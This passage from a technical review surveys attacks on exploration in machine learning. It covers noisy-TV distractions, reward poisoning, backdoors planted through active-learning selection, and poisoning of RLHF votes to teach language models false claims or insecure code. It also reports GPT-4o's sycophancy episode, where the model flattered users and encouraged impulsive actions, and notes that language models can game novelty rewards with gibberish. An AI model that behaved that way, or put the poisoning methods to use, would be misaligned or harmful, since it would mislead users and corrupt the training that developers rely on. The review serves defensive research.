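With a weight of 0.01, the ten-channel television adds 0.023 to the total reward at each step. Suppose future rewards lose 1% of their value for each step of delay, and the run ends at the exit. Putting off the exit by one step lowers the value of the exit reward by 0.01 and adds 0.023 from the television. The same is true at every later step, so the agent maximizes its reward by never leaving.

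In the experiment, the television drastically slowed learning, though some agents reached the goal consistently after long training. Burda and colleagues had not seen the problem in the games and built the television to demonstrate it. They point out that anything the agent's model is too simple to predict, or that depends on information the agent can't see, has the same effect as true randomness.

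A count-based bonus would fade on ten channels, since the agent would soon have seen each one many times, but not on white noise, where practically every picture is new. Le, Do and colleagues (2024) used endless noise in *Beyond Surprise*. Their agent searched a maze for a red box and could look at a fresh noise image at any time, as if it carried the television with it. One of the bonuses they tested, *random network distillation*, rewards errors in predicting a fixed, randomly generated network's output for the current image. The network always gives the same output for the same image, so its output for a few repeating channels would soon become predictable, but its output for fresh noise does not.

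Agents without a bonus scored about 0.85 out of 1 on average. Random network distillation did poorly, and only Le and colleagues' own bonus beat having none, with a score of about 0.9. Their method stores past prediction errors in a memory and rewards the agent only for errors that the memory can't reconstruct.

### Bonuses that fade when there is nothing left to learn

Caron and colleagues analyse a bonus based on *information gain*, the amount by which a new observation reduces the agent's uncertainty about how its environment works. They prove that this bonus falls to zero as the agent gathers more data, provided that the agent's initial beliefs don't rule out the truth and some technical conditions hold. A bonus based on prediction error isn't guaranteed to do so in a random environment.

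Computing information gain exactly takes a lot of computation, so a common substitute is to train several models and measure how much their predictions differ. The bonus is the entropy of their averaged prediction minus the average entropy of their separate predictions. If one model assigns probability 1 to channel 3 and another assigns probability 1 to channel 7, the bonus is ln 2, or about 0.69. Once both assign every channel a probability of 1/10, the two terms are equal and the bonus is zero.

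*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) proposes rewarding *learning progress* instead. A second network estimates how large the model's error would have been before its latest update, and the bonus is that estimate minus the current error, both on a logarithmic scale. An agent watching the television earns almost nothing, because the update barely changes the error.

The table compares bonuses in a simple car-control task by the share of 100 regions of the task that agents visited. In the noisy version, an extra action froze the car and replaced the reading of its position and speed with random numbers.

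| Bonus | Without noise | With noise | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
| Disagreement between models | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Prediction error minus estimated noise | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |
| Prediction error on features the agent controls | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

Disagreement lost a third of its coverage even though its bonus for noise should eventually fade. The proof that it fades concerns the long run, and noise still earns a bonus while the models are learning that it is noise. Learning progress held up best against noise, but without noise it explored less than four of its six rivals did. Its lead over disagreement in the noisy version is uncertain, because each figure is an average of only five runs and the results for learning progress varied widely.

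### When someone places the distraction on purpose

The noise in all these experiments was part of the test setup. The results show how agents fail by accident, and they are not evidence that anyone has attacked a novelty bonus.

A deliberate distraction could be more effective than a stray television, because an adversary could place it near the agent's starting point and replace it whenever the bonus faded. The adversary could also get around bonuses designed to ignore noise. Information gain and learning progress fall to zero on a television showing random noise because the agent has nothing to learn from it, but an endless series of new rooms, each with its own simple and useless pattern, would always give the agent something to learn. This follows from the formulas, but none of these experiments tested it.

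Computer security offers the nearest practical examples. According to *AgentSnare* (2026), website operators trap misbehaving web crawlers, which collect pages automatically, in mazes of generated links. A crawler that follows every new link will keep finding more. *AgentSnare* itself builds a consistent fake environment to divert language-model agents that look for weaknesses in websites. *AgentTrap* (2026) describes how false feedback can waste such an agent's budget. These agents follow the false evidence because it suggests a way in, not because they receive a novelty bonus.

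*Incorporating Deception into CyberBattleSim for Autonomous Defense* (Walter, Ferguson-Walter and Ridley, 2021) tested whether traps could distract reinforcement learners attacking a simulated network. The attackers tried to take over nine real nodes, such as machines and files. Some traps were decoys, which looked real but could not be entered. Others were honeypots, which could be entered but held only fake passwords and links. The attackers wasted more actions when there were more traps, and honeypots wasted more actions than decoys. Traps early on the route worked better than traps near the end.

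The learning attackers explored by epsilon-greedy, so the experiment shows that planned distractions can delay a learning agent, but it did not test novelty bonuses. The attackers also lost 100 points the first time they touched a decoy or honeypot, which gave them an incentive to avoid it. A novelty bonus would have partly offset that penalty. Attackers can also use novelty bonuses. *VCAT* (2024) trains a simulated attacker with one based on random network distillation, to help it find situations that a self-driving car handles badly.

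### Language models that generate their own novelty

Burda and colleagues noted that an agent can earn bonuses without making progress if it is the source of the randomness. A language model is in this position because it writes the answers on which the bonus is based. In a survey, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) warn that a model can inflate its novelty score with incoherent output. It can do this without an outside attacker, because random words are as hard to predict as white noise.

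Recent training methods limit the reward for such output. *ExTra* (2026) compares each answer with earlier answers to the same prompt and gives a novelty bonus only if the answer is correct. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) also restricts the bonus to correct answers, and measures how improbable they are under a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. Because the copy is frozen, the standard does not drift as training changes the model.

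*CDE* (2025) caps the bonus at a fixed fraction of the size of the task reward. If the cap is one half and a wrong answer earns a task reward of −1, its total reward can't exceed −0.5, however unusual the answer is. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) adds a penalty so that a few extremely unlikely words can't dominate the bonus.

Nonsense is harder to exclude when no program can check the answer, as with an essay. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) scores answers by comparing them in pairs and adds a novelty bonus with a weight of 0.1. The bonus, adapted from *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025), is high when the model's internal representation of an answer differs from those of its other answers to the same prompt. An answer can be unusual because it is bad, so this method relies on the comparisons and the low weight to keep such answers from scoring highest.

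*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a trained model to judge whether answers differ in meaning as well as wording, and rewards diversity together with quality. On five benchmarks of this kind of task, this method produced better and more novel answers than training for quality alone did.

### Poisoning the task reward

There is much more research on deliberate attacks against the other part of the formula, the task reward. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) shows when an attacker can corrupt the rewards of agents whose actions, unlike those of a bandit algorithm, also determine which state they reach next, and how long such an attack takes.

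The victim uses *Q-learning*. It keeps a table of values Q(s, a), each an estimate of the total future reward after taking action a in state s, with a reward k steps later multiplied by γ^k. It chooses actions from these values by epsilon-greedy. The attacker sees the table, can raise or lower each reward by at most Δ, and wants the victim to take particular actions in certain target states.

Changing every reward by Δ shifts a value by at most Δ(1 + γ + γ² + …), which equals Δ/(1 − γ). To make the agent choose a worse action, the attacker has to close the gap between its value and the best action's. Raising one value and lowering the other closes at most 2Δ/(1 − γ). If g is the largest such gap the attacker has to reverse, then:

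- the attack fails in the long run if Δ is below g(1 − γ)/2;
- a successful attack exists if Δ is above g(1 + γ)/2.

In the paper's example, an agent moves along a row of five states. Each move carries a penalty of 0.1, and the goal at the right-hand end gives a reward of 1. The attacker wants the agent to walk into the wall at the left-hand end. With γ = 0.9, the gap is about 0.139, so the attack is impossible below 0.0069 and feasible above 0.132. The theorems don't settle whether it is feasible between these limits, but in simulations attacks also succeeded at 0.1. Zhang and colleagues suggest designing rewards so that the best action is worth much more than the others, which raises the limit below which attacks are impossible.

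The attack's speed depends on where the agent goes, because the attacker can change a reward only when the agent earns it. The simplest attack applies a fixed change to each combination of state and action, then waits for the agent to try them all. Under epsilon-greedy, the wait can grow exponentially with the number of states. For example, with two actions and an ε of 0.1, an agent that currently favours moving left moves right only 5% of the time. The chance of three moves to the right in a row is then 1 in 8,000, and each further state makes a straight run about 20 times less likely.

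A faster attack uses the agent's current table to steer it. The attacker temporarily rewards moves towards the target state farthest from the start, changes the agent's choice there, and then repeats the process for the next target. In environments such as grids, the time needed grows only polynomially with the total number of states if there are few target states.

In the five-state example, the agent's table didn't match what the attacker wanted for about 9,430 of 100,000 steps under the fixed attack with Δ = 0.2. The steering attack with Δ = 1 reduced this to about 30 steps. This reduction required the larger limit on changes, and at Δ = 0.1 adaptive attacks were no faster than fixed ones.

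The bandit attackers described earlier had to cancel the evidence from each exploratory trial, but exploration also helps this attacker by taking the agent to states where the attacker needs to change the agent's behaviour. A novelty bonus that spread visits more evenly might make a fixed attack succeed sooner, and a well-placed distraction might help steer the agent. Zhang and colleagues tested neither possibility.

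Later attacks require less knowledge. In *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Xu, Zeng and Singh made agents learn poor behaviour by corrupting rewards in a small fraction of training steps, without knowing the learning algorithm or how the environment worked. In a follow-up, *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Xu and Singh steered agents towards behaviour the attacker had chosen.

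Some environments resist attack even when the agent has no special defence. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies environments in which each reward is a weighted sum of an action's features. Actions with overlapping features have linked rewards, so an attacker may be unable to make one action look worse without changing the reward of another. The paper gives an exact test for whether an attacker can enforce a chosen behaviour with changes to rewards whose average per round becomes negligible over time.

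They tried it on simplified models of three control tasks, with 100 environments predicted to be vulnerable and 100 predicted to be robust for each task. Attacks achieved the attacker's goal in 97% to 100% of the vulnerable environments and failed in 88% to 93% of the robust ones. Some of the victims used LSVI-UCB, which adds a bonus for uncertainty, so the attacks did defeat agents with an exploration bonus, but they did so by corrupting the task reward.

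## Planting examples for an active learner to select

An attacker can poison an active learner even if every label it receives is correct. The learner selects the examples it is least certain about for people to label, so anyone who can add examples to its pool can also influence which ones people label.

The learner starts with a few labelled examples and a large unlabelled pool. It trains on the labelled examples, scores everything in the pool with its acquisition function, and sends the highest-scoring examples to people for labelling. It then adds the newly labelled examples to its training data, retrains, and repeats until the labelling budget runs out. Some systems instead score each example as it arrives and send it for labelling if the score passes a threshold.

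### Three ways to score uncertainty

A classifier gives each possible label a probability p. The most common acquisition functions turn these probabilities into a single number:

- *Least confidence* is 1 minus the highest probability. The learner picks the examples with the highest values.
- *Margin* is the gap between the two highest probabilities. The learner picks the examples with the smallest gaps.
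- *Entropy* is −Σ p ln p, summed over all labels. It is highest when every label is equally likely, and the learner picks the highest values.

Suppose a classifier sorts pictures into cats, dogs and foxes:

| Picture | Cat | Dog | Fox | Least confidence | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.09 |
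| C | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.39 |

All three functions rank picture C last. Margin ranks A first because the classifier gives cat and dog nearly equal probabilities. The other two rank B first because B could also be a fox. With only two labels, all three always rank examples in the same order, so an attacker wouldn't need to know which one the learner uses.

### How planted examples use up the budget

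Suppose 100 of the 10,000 images in a pool are planted, and the learner asks for 100 labels in each round. Random selection would pick about one planted image in the first round. Uncertainty sampling would pick all 100 if the learner were less certain about each of them than about any genuine image.

Labelling an example normally makes the learner more certain about similar ones, but an attacker can prevent this. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Active Transfer Learning* (2021) studies learners that use an existing network to convert each image into a list of numbers, and train a new classifier on those lists. The attacker slightly alters pictures of different things so that the network converts them all into the same list. People still see an ordinary cat or dog and label it correctly, so the classifier receives identical inputs with conflicting labels. It therefore stays uncertain about these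 images, and the learner selects more of them for labelling. In the experiments, the learner selected planted images almost exclusively.

More classes make this attack stronger because a wider mix of conflicting labels keeps the entropy higher. Like the random television in the previous section, these images never become predictable.

### A hidden trigger in correctly labelled images

*Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (Zhi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses planted examples to create a *backdoor*. A model with a backdoor gives the answer the attacker wants when an input contains a particular pattern, the *trigger*, and behaves normally otherwise.

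In the paper's scenario, a company has a working classifier and uses active learning to adapt it to a new kind of image. The attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters, and can alter some of the new images before they enter the pool. The attacker can't change any labels or see the original training data.

The attacker ranks the new images by entropy and looks near the top for ones that really belong to the target class, such as trucks, then adds a faint trigger to each. Because the trigger might make the model more confident, the attacker tries many slightly blurred, noisy or brighter versions and keeps the one the model is least certain about, repeating this up to 15 times. Annotators correctly label the images as trucks. During retraining, the model learns to associate the trigger with trucks, and the attacker can then add the trigger to any picture to get it classified as a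 truck.

Zhi and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and SVHN (house numbers). They built each pool by distorting images until the model misclassified them. The learner could select 10% of the pool for labelling, in ten equal rounds. The table shows the results when planted images made up 1% of the pool and the trigger was a faint wave pattern. "Labelled" is the share of planted images that the learner selected, and "success" is the share of test images with the trigger that the model put in the target class.

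| Selection rule | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 9% labelled, 20% success | 10% labelled, 22% success | 11% labelled, 84% success |
| Entropy | 74% labelled, 48% success | 80% labelled, 34% success | 86% labelled, 94% success |
| Margin | 27% labelled, 38% success | 12% labelled, 27% success | 24% labelled, 91% success |
| Least confidence | 82% labelled, 52% success | 76% labelled, 35% success | 89% labelled, 94% success |

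About a tenth of the test images belong to the target class anyway, so a success rate of 10% means the trigger has no effect.

Active learning contributed little to the highest success rate, 94%. That rate comes from SVHN, where the attack succeeded 84% of the time under random selection, even though people labelled only about a tenth of the planted images. The model learns this trigger so easily that selection adds only ten percentage points. Selection helped much more on CIFAR-10, where least confidence raised success from 20% to 52%, or from 16% to 48% with half as many planted images. When Zhi and colleagues forced the learner to label all of this smaller set in the first round, success was 46%, so better selection would hardly have helped the attacker.

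Nearly all selections of planted images happened in the first round, before retraining changed which images the model was uncertain about. On CIFAR-10 with least confidence, planted images received 82% of that round's labels. Over all ten rounds they could receive at most a tenth, because there were only as many planted images as labels in a single round. The model's accuracy on ordinary images didn't fall, so a company that monitored only accuracy would not notice the attack.

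Margin selected far fewer planted images, probably because the attacker had tuned them for entropy. An image can have high entropy without a near tie between its two most likely labels, as in picture B. The type of trigger also mattered. A small patch had no effect on SVHN and reached at most 35% on CIFAR-10.

The attack depends even more on access to the model. When the attacker tuned the images on a different model, the learner selected them, and the attack succeeded, only about as often as under random selection. An image that confuses one model often doesn't confuse another, even when the two perform equally well. Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019), in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, argue that an attacker could plausibly know the whole classifier, because secrecy is an unreliable defence. But keeping the model private would make this version of the attack much harder.

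Adding a trigger without tuning the image can make selection less likely. With the patch on Fashion-MNIST, entropy-based selection picked 2% of untuned planted images, while random selection picked 13%. Tuning the images raised the entropy-based rate to 62%.

Mendez (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks in Active Learning*, compared triggers added before and after selection, without tuning them for uncertainty. On handwritten digits, one trigger's success rate varied between about 60% and 100% from round to round when the attacker added it before selection, and stayed close to 100% when the attacker added it afterwards. Adding it afterwards requires access to the labelling process, which an outsider rarely has. In attacks that also changed the labels, the trigger worked best on the selected images the model was most certain about and worst on those it was least certain about. Adding the trigger to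 the images most likely to be selected may therefore be a poor way to teach it to the model.

### Getting past a commercial labelling service

An earlier attack needed less knowledge of the model. In *Double-Cross Attacks*, Sanchez Vicarte, Wang and Fletcher (2021) studied an attacker who can only submit images and see the model's response. In one example, a classifier blocks racist advertisements. The attacker uploads harmless advertisements with a faint trigger, and annotators correctly mark them as acceptable. After the classifier is retrained, the attacker puts the same trigger on racist advertisements to get them through.

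The attacker trains a separate network to generate a trigger that is hard to see and makes the victim uncertain. In the easier version, the victim returns its probabilities, so the attacker can measure the margin directly. In the harder version it returns only a label, and the attacker treats a wrong label as a sign of uncertainty. The victim sent every image with a margin below 0.3 to annotators.

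The attack succeeded over 90% of the time on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, with planted images making up less than 0.1% of the training data. The harder version averaged 68% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on SVHN. The attacker used a stronger trigger after training because annotators would no longer see the images. These results also suggest that margin sampling is not inherently resistant, since this attack was tuned for it.

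In June 2020, the researchers tried part of the attack on SageMaker, an Amazon service that selects images for labelling and sends them to paid workers. They used their own model and 1,000 images, 210 of them with triggers. Every image with a trigger met the service's default condition for human labelling, a margin below 0.5. Workers gave 98.1% of these images the label the attacker wanted, which was also the true label, so accurate labelling helped the attacker. They correctly labelled 99.1% of the other images. Workers could answer "unsure", but even in the class where triggers caused the most doubt, they did so for only 8.6% of the altered images. The experiment tested only selection and labelling, and the evidence that retraining creates the backdoor comes from the simulations.

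Training the trigger generator took up to about 520,000 submissions to the victim, which a service could limit or notice. An attacker could stop earlier, but the trigger was then often easier to see.

They also tested a defence that trains the model to ignore small changes to images. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the attack's success rate to between 16% and 23%, but lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 95% to 90%. Filtering out strange-looking images is another option, but it conflicts with the purpose of active learning, since unfamiliar images are often the most useful for training.

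### When planted examples stop hurting

An attacker who wants to make a classifier generally inaccurate has a harder task, because correct labels tend to repair the damage. In *Adversarial Active Learning*, Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues (2014) warned that security systems especially need active learning because their opponents keep changing tactics, but that it also gives those opponents new ways to attack. In *Adversarial Learning*, a different group, Miller, Hu and colleagues (2017), objected that the 2014 attack seemed to depend on annotators mislabelling the planted examples, and tested whether an attack could work with correct labels.

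The first experiment used two overlapping clouds of points, one for each class, and a classifier that separates them with a straight line. The learner started with five labelled points from each class, then repeatedly requested a label for the point nearest its current line. Before each request, the attacker planted a point exactly on that line, choosing the one expected to help the learner least. As a result, every label the learner requested was for a planted point.

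On average over ten trials, the attack tilted the line away from its best position and reduced accuracy for about the first 15 requests, but it did no lasting harm. Once the line was close to its best position, the planted points may have helped, because a correct label for a point on the line shows which way the line should move.

The delay was much longer when the classifier had to tell handwritten fives from sixes using 784 pixels. One likely reason is that a boundary in 784 dimensions can be wrong in many more ways than a line on a flat surface, so the attacker has more unhelpful examples to choose from. Some of the planted images looked like a five and a six on top of each other. A classifier trained on all the data, rather than a person, labeled them. Miller and colleagues point out that human annotators can reject an example they can't confidently classify. That might stop such images,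 but it would not stop a normal-looking image of a truck with a faint trigger.

### Choosing the most useful example instead

Miller and colleagues also tested a rule called *maximum expected utility*, which estimates how useful a label would be. For each candidate, the rule retrains the classifier once for every label people might give. It then estimates the accuracy of each retrained version and averages the estimates, weighting each by the label's current estimated probability.

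Suppose a filter gives a message a 60% chance of being spam. If retraining on the message would give an estimated accuracy of 85% with the label "spam" and 80% with the label "not spam", the message's expected utility is 0.6 × 85% + 0.4 × 80% = 83%. The learner requests a label for the message with the highest expected utility.

The rule estimates accuracy using the known labels where they exist and the old classifier's predictions elsewhere. With a pool of 190 examples and two possible labels, it has to retrain the classifier 380 times to choose one example, which would be impractical for a large neural network.

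With this rule, errors fell fastest at the start, and the attack had little effect. But the rule chose many examples from the same class, which biased the classifier, and the classifier settled on a worse boundary with or without an attack. A spam filter with this problem might repeatedly request labels for spam and learn too little about ordinary mail. The boundary may also be worse because the rule favours retrained classifiers that agree with the old one, including where the old one is wrong.

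The test also favoured this defence, because the attacker always planted the example with the lowest expected utility, which a rule that picks the highest would avoid. An attacker who knew about the rule could plant examples that score well on it, but Miller and colleagues didn't test this.

### Mixing the selection rules

The proposed defence mixes two rules. With probability p, the learner picks an example by expected utility or at random, and otherwise it picks the most uncertain one. The mixtures in the reported results used expected utility. Accuracy under attack improved as p rose from 0.25 to 0.75, and p made little difference when there was no attack. Purely random selection withstood the attack but did poorly on the digits when there was no attacker.

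The price of random picks depends on how much more an uncertain example teaches than a random one. As a rough illustration, suppose it teaches three times as much, and a learner that always picks uncertain examples needs 1,000 labels. If the attacker captures every uncertain pick with an example that teaches nothing, only the random picks help:

| Share of random picks | Labels needed without an attack | Labels needed under attack |
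|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | never learns enough |
| One quarter | 1,200 | 12,000 |
| One half | 1,500 | 6,000 |
| Three quarters | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| All | 3,000 | 3,000 |

A half-random learner therefore needs 500 extra labels when nobody attacks. It can keep learning under attack, but it then needs twice as many labels as a learner that picks entirely at random.

In practice, the disadvantage of random selection may be much smaller. In the experiments by Zhi and colleagues, random selection gave slightly higher accuracy than entropy with the same number of labels on the new CIFAR-10 images (57.5% against 55.3%) and on SVHN (62.2% against 61.1%). Entropy did better only on Fashion-MNIST (53.1% against 50.3%). These runs included planted images, but accuracy was similar without them. In cases like the first two, a company would lose no accuracy by replacing entropy with random selection.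 Margin matched random selection on CIFAR-10 and beat it by about 2 points on each of the other two datasets.

Theoretical results also show that corruption in the pool can limit how many labels active learning saves. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (2022) analyses learners that must guarantee some of their predictions despite an attack, for example when translating a rare language for which experts are expensive. Under the strictest form of guarantee, a learner that chooses its examples can need substantially fewer labels than one that doesn't, but only if the corrupted share of the pool is small.

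Random selection is less useful against a backdoor, which may need only a few dozen labelled examples. A learner that can label 1,000 examples and chooses half of them by uncertainty could still select 100 planted images. Retraining may make the model less uncertain about some of these images before the learner selects them, but even purely random selection didn't protect the model on SVHN.

Zhi and colleagues suggest randomizing the choice of acquisition function or combining several, but they didn't test either. Combining least confidence, margin and entropy might stop images tuned for only one of them. The combination would do little against an image for which the model considers every label equally likely, since that image gets the maximum uncertainty score on all three. Adding a function that measures something else, such as how much an example differs from those already labelled, would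 make the combination stronger. The attacker would then have to plant images that differ from one another and also leave the model uncertain.

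## Preference feedback collected to train language models

Outsiders judge a language model's answers, and on a public chatbot they also write the prompts. They cannot plant doctored answers the way an attacker plants pictures for an active learner, because the model writes the answers itself. How much they can achieve through their judgments and prompts depends partly on how the training explores.

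### How training on comparisons explores

The simplest form of RLHF collects all its comparisons before training starts, using answers from the starting model. The reward model usually rests on the assumption that people choose the first answer in a pair with probability

e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂),

where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the two answers. If the rewards differ by 1, people pick the better answer 73% of the time, and if they differ by 3, they do so 95% of the time. As the language model changes during training, it starts to write answers unlike any that people judged, and the reward model has to guess how good they are. A fixed dataset can't correct those guesses. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) adds that it uses expensive human feedback inefficiently.

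Online RLHF repeatedly collects human preferences on the current model's answers, and an optimism bonus can steer the model towards answers that random sampling would rarely produce. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) adds such a bonus with a one-line change to direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones without using a separate reward model. In a small experiment, the modified method matched other variants of DPO with significantly less preference data. Zhang and colleagues compute their bonus directly from stored comparisons, because estimates based on the current model's own answers are unreliable when past comparisons cover few kinds of answer.

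Some exploration bonuses fail to encourage exploration. RLHF normally penalizes the language model for drifting away from a *reference model*, often the version from before preference training. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* analyses methods whose bonus is the highest score that any model could reach after this penalty is subtracted. The penalty is small for answers that the reference model often gives, so the bonus tends to favour those answers. With the most common form of the penalty, training leads to the same set of models with or without the bonus. The paper's corrected bonus favours answers that the reference model rarely gives.

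A system can also write many answers and choose which two to show people. Asghari and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, generate 16 answers to each prompt, which makes 120 possible pairs. Their reward model has 100 small networks attached, each with different random starting weights. Every network predicts how likely a person is to prefer the first answer in a pair, and the system shows people the pair whose predictions vary most. Like the disagreement bonus in reinforcement learning, this variance, the system's acquisition function, is zero when every network predicts a 50% chance. In one example, the prompt asked whether a comment was positive or negative. The least useful pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most useful was "positive" and "Neutral".

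Researchers disagree about which pairs of responses are worth labeling. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) seeks out near-ties because they are the most ambiguous. The two new methods in *ActiveUltraFeedback* instead select pairs with a large predicted gap in quality, and the system they belong to matched or beat ordinary datasets with as little as a sixth of the labels. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compared random choice with an uncertainty-based rule in online DPO, with the same number of labels for each, and found that random choice was hard to beat.

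The largest reported saving comes from Asghari and colleagues, whose system needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match training on a fixed set of 200,000. Part of the saving came from updating the model after every 64 comparisons rather than from the choice of pairs. A larger AI model, trained on real human choices, simulated people who always answered honestly. They also extrapolate to a thousandfold saving at a million comparisons. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) had already reported that a form of Thompson sampling needed far fewer comparisons than random sampling.

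### Votes from users of a deployed chatbot

According to *General Exploratory Bonus*, developers have used repeated rounds of online RLHF to train Claude and Llama models. Companies have said less about training on votes from ordinary users. The most detailed account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which explains why the company withdrew an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, within days of its release.

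OpenAI's update to GPT-4o added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited this behaviour. Votes can favour agreeable answers, so they probably made the problem worse. In an earlier statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

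OpenAI's standard tests before release looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage and went ahead with the release.

This happened without anyone attacking the system. Users voted for answers they liked, and training gave their votes too much influence. The episode confirms that public votes can affect a widely used model, but the feedback came from a very large number of people. OpenAI didn't say how much weight it gave the votes or how it screened them, so its account doesn't show whether a small group could do the same on purpose.

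### Teaching a model a false claim by voting

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of a few hundred dishonest votes. Their attacker is an ordinary user who can write prompts and vote on the answers, but can't write the answers or affect the training data in any other way.

Such an attacker can reward a false claim only after the model has made it, so if the model almost never makes the claim, the attacker rarely has a chance to vote for it. If a prompt makes the model repeat the claim every time, a vote has little effect because the claim is already nearly certain in that context. Votes have the most effect between these extremes. In a simplified case with two possible answers, where the false one has probability p, the attacker gets to approve it with probability p, and each approval produces a training update proportional to 1 − p. The average update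 per prompt is therefore proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50%, 0.09 when p is 10% or 90%, and about 0.01 when p is 1%.

The attacker therefore writes prompts that make the model about equally likely to give a true answer or a false one. This makes the model explore a claim it would hardly ever produce in normal sampling. The prompts must also resemble the questions other people will ask, or what the model learns won't carry over to those questions.

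Hillel and colleagues first checked that prompts can get a model to give the false answer. GPT-5 gave it 43% of the time, Qwen 2.5-7B 47%, and Zephyr-7B 68%. They used GPT-5 only for this check and ran the training experiments on the two small models, which each have about 7 billion parameters.

The main experiments trained Zephyr on 2,000 records, of which 200 came from the attacker and the rest from a public dataset of ordinary feedback. The training method, KTO, uses single answers marked good or bad, much like thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. The multiple-choice tests had two options, one of which was the attacker's.

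| What the attacker promoted | Chosen in multiple-choice tests | Given in open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| A made-up animal | 51% to 65%, up from 5% | No clear effect |
| False financial news | 81%, up from 34% | No clear effect |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |

For the made-up animal, the higher figure comes from prompts that also included the question the attacker wanted to influence. On a two-option test, a rise from 5% to 51% means the model went from almost always rejecting the claim to choosing at about chance level. That is a large change, but a much weaker effect than if the model stated the claim in response to an open question.

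The false claims rarely changed the model's open-ended answers. With up to 5,000 training records, up to 40% of them poisoned, the model went back to its earlier answers. In a preliminary test with 10,000 records, half of them poisoned, it gave the attacker's answer 16% of the time. The exception was insecure code, where the attack encouraged the model to switch off a standard check on a website's identity, something it already knew how to do. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening an existing habit is easier than overturning what a model knows.

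The researchers also placed false answers about the made-up animal directly into the training data, which an ordinary user can't do. The model then chose the false claim in 97% of multiple-choice tests and gave it in 93% of open-ended answers, so preference training can teach new "facts" thoroughly. Users can still carry out the attack without writing the answers themselves, but this limit seems to make it much less effective on open-ended questions.

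The attack still worked when 100 poisoned records were mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones. The model chose the false news 73% of the time, compared with 34% without any poisoning. Hillel and colleagues conclude that the number of poisoned records matters more than their share. The poisoned records all favor the false news, and ordinary feedback on other subjects does little to counter them. On a real service, other people would also ask about the stock market and vote for true answers, so this result probably applies best to subjects that few other users raise.

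*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) cites a proof that an attacker who adds false comparisons to a fixed dataset must add a number proportional to the dataset's size. This is more reassuring than the result in *LLM Hypnosis*, perhaps because the attacker in the proof wants to control the model's overall behaviour, while the one in *LLM Hypnosis* promotes a single claim.

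The training method also makes a large difference. When Hillel and colleagues repeated the made-up animal experiment with DPO, the attacker's answer appeared in only 11% of multiple-choice tests and 5% of open-ended answers. They call these effects comparable to those under KTO and conclude that the weakness is common to preference training. The figures suggest that DPO is also vulnerable, but 11% is far below the 65% under KTO.

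Scores on a short test of general knowledge and reasoning hardly changed after the attacks, so a company that checked only such scores would miss them. But the researchers did not test any company's real feedback system. They assembled the votes themselves and trained small models on all of them. A company could limit how much each account's votes count, discard prompts that are too similar, or check facts before training. Two hundred votes about one made-up animal would stand out if they came from a single account, but less so if they came from two hundred accounts. Hillel and colleagues told major providers about the attack, but how well it would work against their safeguards is unknown.

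### Annotators who want a different model

Paid annotators can report the wrong preference without needing special prompts, because the developer sends them the answers to judge. *RLHFPoison* (2023) chose which comparisons to flip so that a model would write longer answers, and this worked much better than flipping comparisons at random.

Annotators may also misreport without wanting to damage anything. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies k annotators with different tastes, each of whom wants the finished model to suit them. The developer wants the highest *social welfare*, meaning the annotators' average satisfaction. One strategic annotator can ruin the result of an existing method that pursues this goal by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody really cares about. The method then gives up things that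 people do care about to satisfy that preference.

A method is *strategyproof* if honest reporting is each annotator's best choice whatever the others report. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a strategyproof method with k annotators reaches at most 1/k of the best possible welfare (10% with ten annotators), however much data it has.

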